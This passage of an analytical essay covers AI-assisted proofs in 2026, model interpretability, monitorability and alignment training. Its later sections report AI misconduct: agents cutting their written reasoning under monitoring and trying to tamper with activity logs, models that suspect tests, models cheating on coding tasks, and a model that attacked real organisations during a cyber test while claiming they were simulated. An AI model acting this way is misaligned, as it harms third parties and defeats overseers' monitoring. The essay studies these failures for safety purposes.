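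OpenAI's proof builds a much stronger version of this contrast, which Xie calls a "latent alphabet gadget". Each label sits inside a larger hidden space of binary strings, and a nonlinear decoder recovers it. The noise rarely changes the decoder's output, yet any sufficiently rich family of linear measurements detects it at least one time in eight. The model built this gadget by repeatedly nesting the construction inside itself. The rest of the proof relies mostly on human work, including a theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra that it uses unchanged. In 2018, Barak, Kothari and Steurer tried to reach the same goal by making the test more complicated, but they couldn't fit the parts together. The new proof keeps the test simple and changes the noise.

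The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages Moshkovitz sent on the day of the release, which describe a "completely new bizarre code", "some alien craziness" in place of the field's standard long code and short code. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help and asked Astra, OpenAI's public model, to assemble the gadget's basic properties from claims scattered across the paper.

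I would still call the gadget a new object rather than a new theory, because its definition needs only binary strings, linear algebra and probability, and it does a job that specialists had already described. Specialists were also inventing codes of their own. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the race to publish, Minzer and two doctoral students used a new error-correcting code to prove a weaker relative of the conjecture. They rushed out a 95-page paper on 14 September, three days after Minzer first heard rumours of OpenAI's result, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Moshkovitz also thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code, in which case the conjecture could be proved without the strange one.

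By 18 October, there was a more readable version of the proof. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, credits it to Lance Fortnow, a fellow complexity theorist, who had asked Claude to write it. So a model restated the proof in at most 12 days.

### An algorithm that people simplified in two days

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions such as "x or y or not z" can all be true together. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that for some fixed c > 0 every method needs about 2^(c*n*) steps. On 26 October, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, is

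2^O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero, so it eventually drops below any fixed c, but it does so very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.32 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables, and the O hides a constant that makes the bound worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm just does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer will ever run the part of the algorithm that improves on exhaustive search.

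Specialists absorbed this result much faster than the Unique Games proof. By 28 October, when Fortnow and Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity published *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that gives a worse running time, and Bernardo Subercaseaux had derived a consequence for a different model of computation. In November, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026), by a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument for general readers. A week later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler refutation.

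If the original proof had depended on concepts nobody had, I would expect the first simplified proofs to take months. They took two days, which suggests that the idea was close to what experts already knew, though nobody had found it in 27 years. It is harder to decide whether the idea counts as a combination or a new object, since the simplest proof may leave out whatever was strangest in the first one.

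The Komlós conjecture has gone through a longer version of this process. It says that, given any collection of arrows of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions, each arrow can be pointed forwards or backwards so that no coordinate of the total exceeds a fixed constant. The first proof used AI assistance and heavy machinery, and gave a constant of about 7.5. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes what followed. Another AI-assisted proof cut the constant to about 6.9, and Afonso Bandeira explained a version that needed much less machinery. Karingula and Lovett then found an elementary proof by a different method, so the heavy machinery turned out to matter only for the size of the constant.

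### Spanning trees and fluids

In a network whose links have weights, a *minimum spanning tree* is a set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point. In 1995, Karger, Klein and Tarjan found a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of links, but it makes random choices. In 2002, Pettie and Ramachandran published a method that makes no random choices and is as fast as any such method can be, but nobody knew how its running time grows with the size of the network.

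On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that needs no random choices and takes time proportional to the number of links. If it works only by comparing costs, as is standard for this problem, then the 2002 algorithm is equally fast, up to a constant factor, and for 24 years nobody had been able to prove it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, drew attention to their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. An idea can therefore come entirely from an AI and still be one that specialists can understand before they publish it.

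The Navier–Stokes proofs have a more mixed history. The equations describe how the velocity *u* of a fluid changes under pressure *p*, viscosity ν and an outside force *f*:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + νΔ*u* + *f*

A *blowup* is a smooth flow whose speed becomes infinite in finite time. When a force is allowed, an easy first step is to choose any flow, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over the force. The hard part is choosing a flow that blows up while the leftover force stays smooth. Xie describes the same method in a related set of OpenAI papers on fluids that can carry out any computation.

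Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years building forced blowups for related equations, but the forces were not smooth enough. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used language models to extend this work to smooth forces, and on 15 August they had a proof for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. A check in Lean confirmed it a week later. When they released the proof in early September, Buckmaster apologised for how it read. OpenAI then announced a 166-page proof for forced Navier–Stokes. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup with no outside force, which Terence Tao described on his blog.

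Buckmaster credits the basic idea behind the forced results to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so at least the Euler proof is a very difficult extension of a human programme. OpenAI and Buckmaster disagree about whether news of this work led OpenAI to the forced route, so it is also unsettled where the idea in OpenAI's proof came from.

### Checked and understood

A Lean check establishes that every step follows from the axioms. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement is the theorem people meant. Szeider did this for the 3-SAT result and found it correct for a slightly weaker running time. But a check can succeed even when nobody knows why the theorem is true. The extreme case is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, about the pattern of the prime numbers, which Alpöge proved with Anthropic models in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann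 Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean code is 17.4 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take 604 days.

Some publishers now record how much of a proof people understand. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It has a complete Lean proof, but the site that hosts it labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

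This gap is much older than AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 on a handwritten draft of Johan Håstad's *switching lemma*, a tool for showing that shallow circuits can't compute certain functions. Fortnow checked every step, then went to explain the proof to Michael Sipser, Fortnow's doctoral adviser. Sipser wanted only the intuition, and Fortnow couldn't give it. Fortnow came to understand the lemma years later, by working out a different proof with Sophie Laplante. Fortnow never fully followed some other landmark results, so mathematicians being slow to understand a proof is weak evidence that it contains alien concepts.

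In several cases, bad writing is a better explanation than unfamiliar concepts for why an AI proof is hard to understand. *Product Expansion of Random Codes via Analytic Techniques* (2026) is almost entirely human work, but it uses one proof by ChatGPT that "was not readily understandable". People restructured and rewrote that proof, which they could do only because its content made sense once they had worked it out. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the theorems in Euclid's *Elements* and found that the AI proofs had a distinct style. The concepts in Euclid are more than two thousand years old, so a proof can read strangely without containing an unfamiliar idea.

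AI help also makes the test I proposed harder to interpret, since a specialist who asks a model to explain a proof will follow it sooner. Letovsky, whose 1980s doctoral thesis was on what it means to understand a program, suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that lessons from software might transfer to mathematics. One lesson that seems to me to transfer is that a maintainer who understands a program can change it safely. The equivalent for a proof is being able to use its ideas to prove something else.

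Xie offers one case of this. Håstad's lemma applies to a formula whose clauses contain *k* variables each, when all but a random share *p* of the inputs are fixed. Its bound, (5*pk*)^*s*, gets smaller as *s* grows only if *pk* is below 1/5, so with ten variables per clause, more than 98% of the inputs must be fixed. A lemma in one of OpenAI's October papers works for any fixed value of *pk*, by writing the restricted formula as a weighted sum of simpler ones, some with negative weights. The original proof concerned circuits three layers deep, and Xie used the lemma to obtain a bound for every fixed depth. The lemma is a concept by the definition Schut and colleagues used for chess, since it is useful and someone else could apply it to new cases. Models assisted Xie throughout, so this is a less clean demonstration than teaching a grandmaster.

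### Recombination or new ideas

Much of the evidence supports the view that these results recombine existing ideas on a very large scale. Xie's survey found established theorems applied in fields where nobody had used them before, including a 1983 result about maps without fixed points that settles a famous question about Thompson's group F. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes running many copies of an Anthropic model that searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, and combined and tested them. Separate systems also reached the same results at around the same time. Anthropic's model had the core of its 3-SAT algorithm ten days before OpenAI published one, and on 23 November both companies proved, with different bounds, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. If two systems find the same idea within weeks of each other, it could probably be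 derived from the literature both had learned from, though similar training might also lead both to the same new concept.

Gasarch jokes that AI is "merely combining known ideas" whereas most mathematicians come up with new ones. If Håstad's lemma and Khot's conjecture count as new ideas, the latent alphabet gadget seems to count as one too.

Matrix multiplication is the best example for people who think AI proofs contain ideas nobody had had before. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes roughly *n*^ω steps when *n* is large. The schoolbook method gives ω = 3, and the record before October was about 2.371. OpenAI proved first that 9/4 is achievable and then, on 24 November, that nothing lower is. At ω = 9/4, doubling the size of the tables multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*,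 was more shocked by the second proof, because he had never expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP.

The October proof bounds ω without constructing a competitive algorithm. Volker Strassen had shown that a certain family of measurements determines ω, and the proof bounds every one of them by studying how polynomials multiply. Xie considers this approach new for a bound on ω, but also names a 2026 paper by Alman and Li as an uncited template for it.

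A specialist's surprise measures how hard a problem looked, not how unfamiliar its solution is. Gasarch mentions a more objective standard, the *barrier result*, which is a proof that a given technique can't settle a given question. Researchers had proved barriers for the main ways of improving ω, and OpenAI's argument is of a different type. Barriers can show that the old techniques were not enough, but not that the new argument lies outside human mathematics, and OpenAI's argument rests on Strassen's theory.

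I think the autumn's results contain new combinations and new objects, some of them very strange, but no clear case of a new theory. Superhuman performance therefore doesn't seem to have required concepts that can't be expressed in human terms, at least on problems that people had already posed in those terms. A system that chose its own problems might have more need to invent a theory.

### What a finished proof leaves out

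None of these results can be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The companies haven't published how they trained the models or released the base models, which are needed to tell whether reinforcement learning created an ability or elicited one the base model already had. Many results also depended on search by large numbers of agents.

A finished proof may also use different concepts from the ones the model used to find it. OpenAI released abridged summaries of the reasoning behind a few papers, and Xie compared nine of them with the finished work. The summary for one paper, on charged particles moving near the speed of light, cites an earlier human paper six times, but the finished proof never mentions it, so the proof looks more original than the work behind it. The Unique Games summary shows that the conjecture came up as a step towards a different problem. Its notes are in ordinary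 technical shorthand, which is mild evidence that the search used familiar concepts, but an abridged text can't rule out unfamiliar features inside the network.

Published proofs are also subject to a selection effect. Lean accepts only arguments that the model has translated into definitions Lean can unfold, and readers accept only arguments they can eventually follow. An insight that the model couldn't translate would never appear in a published proof, even if it had helped the model find the proof.

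## 2025 to 2026: whether familiar concepts make goals readable and closer to human values

Comparisons of models before and after RL suggest that training mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already had. If RL also builds goals from existing features that match familiar concepts, an auditor is more likely to be able to find and recognise a model's goal, and the goal is more likely to be close to something people value, though neither is guaranteed.

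### Why an inherited goal should be readable

Marks and colleagues are optimistic that familiar concepts make a model's goals readable. Human writing is full of people lying, flattering and plotting, so researchers have plenty of labelled examples for training a linear probe for deception. If an assistant uses the same representation when it deceives a user, the probe should still detect it. Marks and colleagues also expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar human traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which gives auditors a list to start from. And a network that simulates a character has to represent that character's traits while it runs, so evidence of them should be present when the model misbehaves.

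Anthropic already audits models partly in this way. Before a release, its researchers monitor probes for traits they chose in advance, including deception and awareness of being tested.

### Whether a feature keeps its meaning

A probe fitted to stories about liars works on a trained assistant only if the feature it detects still means the same thing after RL has strengthened or weakened it. Marks and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders fitted to a base model usually work well on its post-trained version, and they take this as a sign that features still represent similar concepts. This is reassuring about features in general, but an autoencoder could still reconstruct the model's activity even if one direction, such as the one for lying, had stopped responding to a kind of convenient exaggeration that training rewarded.

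Checking for such a change is hard because the auditor would need correctly labelled misleading answers from the finished model, including those that fooled the graders. People can label only what they can judge, which was also the difficulty with the diamond in the vault. A probe might score 95% on stories about liars but do no better than chance on the answers that fooled the graders, and the auditor would see only the 95%. KataGo's estimates of whether a group of stones is safe failed in a similar way, on positions that almost never occur in ordinary games.

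### Looking where the light is

Marks and colleagues worry that current tools mostly find inherited features, which would make models look more human-like than they are. They call this a *streetlight effect*, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

How much researchers overestimate the share of inherited features depends on how much harder the new ones are to name. Suppose 100 features drive a model's choices, 60 inherited and 40 new. If researchers can name 80% of the inherited features and 10% of the new ones, their list will have 48 inherited features and 4 new ones, making it 92% inherited when the true share is 60%.

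Some current tools have this bias because they report what they find in words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers as a list of tokens. The lens relies on an estimate of how small changes in a layer's activity affect the model's output, averaged over many positions in text. The new version sorts the activity into clusters, in practice mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts, and filters out tokens that look spurious. These changes make the lens better at its purpose, finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. However, a pattern that no word fits would presumably also give a poor readout, so the filtering could remove an alien feature along with the noise.

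The teams best placed to close this gap have mostly stopped trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's team published in December 2025, describes a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic towards research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable and that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get, and the translation tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

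The tools may be good enough for a model whose goals consist of familiar concepts, since they work on concepts we have words for. They help much less in deciding whether a model's goals also include unfamiliar concepts, because only a nearly complete account of the goals could rule that out.

### Reasoning that people can follow

Auditors also read what a model writes before it answers. This works only if the model writes down the steps that matter, in words that have their usual meaning. Marks and colleagues use the term *neuralese* for a private language that RL might reinforce because it improves performance, even though people can't understand it.

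OpenAI's o3 showed something like an early form of this. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that its reasoning used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in places where their ordinary meanings made little sense. The drift was only partial, since o3 also wrote about its grader in plain English. Odd wording is weak evidence of odd ideas, because people who work together for years develop shorthand that outsiders can't read.

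The changes testers reported in 2026 have more to do with what models leave out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, uses *monitorability* to mean how well monitors can catch a system that misbehaves. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that several of the properties it depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

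凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when testers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the testers gave explicit instructions, the result shows that models can do this but doesn't measure how often they do it unprompted.

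Developers have reported similar changes. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. Some of its agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning stayed transparent when they did. The evaluator METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November 2026 model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

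Reasoning that a model doesn't write down may still use human concepts, just as someone who multiplies two numbers mentally uses the same concepts as someone who does it on paper. But without written reasoning, auditors lose the easiest way to check whether it does. As models write less, auditors depend more on tools that read internal activity, and therefore on the assumption that those tools can detect the relevant features.

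### Models that suspect a test

If auditors can't read a goal directly, they can try to infer it from behaviour. A model that behaves well in thousands of varied situations probably has decent goals, unless it behaves well because it thinks someone is testing it. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

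A rough calculation shows how much suspecting a test weakens the evidence from clean runs. A model that always behaves well when it suspects a test, and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't, would misbehave in 2% of all runs if it suspected a test in 96% of them. Its chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so 100 clean runs would raise the odds that a model is truly well behaved, rather than this kind, by a factor of only about 7.5. If this kind of model suspected a test in half of its runs, ten clean runs would raise those odds by a factor of about 18.

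Real tests are probably more informative than evidence that a model considered the possibility of a test, because the model may have dismissed it. Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring how these suspicions influence behaviour. It gives an investigator tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each audit transcript for whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company says little or nothing about how the awareness changed behaviour, including whether it made the model act better or worse.

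In a case from July 2026, a model that suspected a test behaved worse, though one would expect the opposite. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one evaluation it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often concluded that its targets were part of the exercise, gave invalid reasons for thinking so, and used that conclusion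 as an excuse.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation is simulated. This seems right, since a model that harms people whenever it can persuade itself they are fictional is dangerous anyway. A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore removes much of the value of good behaviour as evidence, but little of the value of bad behaviour.

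### Knowing what is good and acting on it

Finding a concept of goodness inside a model would not show that the model cares about goodness. A novelist who writes a convincing villain has to know what kindness is, and so does the villain who exploits it. A con artist needs to understand trust better than most honest people do. A base model has learned to write dialogue for such characters, so it must represent what they know, whatever the assistant built from it ends up pursuing.

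A model can use its concept of harm to predict what a person would say about an action, to describe the action when someone asks, or to decide whether to take it. Only the third use makes the concept part of the model's goals, since the first two are matters of knowledge.

In simulated versions of the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 directly about its targets. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that doing so would harm real people. It had the relevant concept and applied it correctly, but this did not reliably stop it from attacking. The effect was strongest in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

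The question may have prompted the model to think about the matter, which it hadn't done during the task. In that case, its concern for people would be real but easily displaced by a task. That would be better than indifference but harder for an auditor to detect, because the model would show its concern in any conversation about ethics.

In one sense, the incident also fits Marks and colleagues' prediction that harmful motives will look familiar, since people often find bad reasons to believe that nobody will get hurt. But such a motive is much easier to recognise after an incident than to list beforehand, and an auditor with probes only for ambition, paranoia and resentment might have found nothing.

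### Rewarding good traits

If having a concept isn't enough, developers can try to reinforce acting on it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this in June 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care over irreversible risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, including health and law, each with criteria for a good answer.

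In one example, a student has lost the data from a lab experiment, and the report is due in 45 minutes. A model without the special training suggested including typical figures labelled as illustrative. The model with the training told the student not to invent anything, to hand in an incomplete report and to explain what had happened.

The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary RL data with these conversations and compared it with a model trained on only ordinary data, using the same amount of computing. They then varied the 5% to find out what caused the gains.

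| What the 5% contained | Tested on | Result against the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| All traits, all domains | 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit | Better on 44, by 9.1 points on average over all 53 |
| Health conversations only | 19 tests unrelated to health | Better on 17, by 11.3 points on average over all 19 |
| Everything except health and science | Tests of health and mental health | Similar gains |
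| All traits, but rewarded for general helpfulness | 10 representative tests | No significant gain on any |

The last row is the most useful control because it used the same conversations and changed only the reward, so extra time spent on ethical problems can't explain the gains. The health-only result resembles emergent misalignment in reverse, with good conduct in one area spreading to others. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 without any extra coding examples, though it still cheated often.

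The trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. A prompt telling it to act as a bad medical adviser cut its average score on health tests from 0.46 to 0.34, while the ordinary model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.14. When the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice, a model that had received the trait training lost 0.08 on a general test of misalignment, and a model without it lost 0.36. The second comparison is weaker evidence for the effect of trait training, because the other model had received no RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that large amounts of ordinary RL might also make good behaviour persist.

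They think the trait training entrenches a beneficial persona. This would be the hopeful version of the persona selection model.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

Marks and colleagues favour an easier approach, which is to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text so that the model has better characters to pick from. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of badly behaved AIs made the finished assistant behave worse, and more descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

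OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests this at a larger scale. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, such as invented news articles and film plots, about AIs that choose the right action. Another copy trained on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same training on example answers and the same RL on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, coding and related subjects. None received safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

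On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The gap narrowed on textbook questions less similar to the documents. In seven tests using ordinary conversation, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same on five. The good examples led to less blackmail, but the bad examples led to better answers on a set of difficult moral trade-offs. When the three models acted as agents in tests, their average scores were indistinguishable.

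Models trained on either kind of document scored at least as high on every conversation test as models trained without them. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds make AI misconduct more prominent to the model, which may then learn good behaviour more efficiently from RL. OpenAI calls the results preliminary, since it used only one dataset of about 340 million tokens, and says that adding documents earlier, during pretraining, might work better.

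The two studies are consistent with a distinction between having a concept and acting on it. The documents gave the model more information about good and bad AIs, which helped mainly with questions that resembled the documents. Rewarding good conduct changed behavior in many settings. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different models and training.

### Better goals or better test scores

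The broad gains from trait training could mean that the model cares more about honesty and people's welfare, or that it has become better at working out which answers score well on tests of honesty and welfare. Either change would raise scores on many tests at once, including tests in unfamiliar subjects.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether the trained model did better only because it refused more often. It refused 24% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13% for the ordinary model, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. When they counted only questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

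Jagadeesh and colleagues also considered whether the training had made the model more aware of being tested. Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts from real use, which gave the model fewer clues that it was being tested. The trained model did better on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37, roughly three times as much. Some of that difference may arise because a model that already does well on ordinary requests has less room to improve, but part of the larger gain could also come from recognising tests. The gain on real prompts makes it unlikely that recognising tests explains the whole improvement, though they don't claim to have ruled out a contribution.

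The study of documents gives another reason for caution. During RL on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, scores improved on every conversation test except blackmail, although nothing in that training rewarded good character. It seems more likely that the tests partly measure how well a model reasons, including about what a good answer looks like, than that practice at mathematics improves its character.

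Cotra, an AI risk researcher, sees the same difficulty across the industry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

A more direct experiment would use the method that revealed reward-seeking in o3. Researchers could give some copies of a trait-trained model documents saying that graders reward confident overstatement while users want candour, and give other copies documents saying the reverse. If trait training had made honesty one of the model's goals, both groups should answer candidly. If the model had instead learned that graders in this kind of conversation reward candour, the copies told that graders reward overstatement should answer less honestly.
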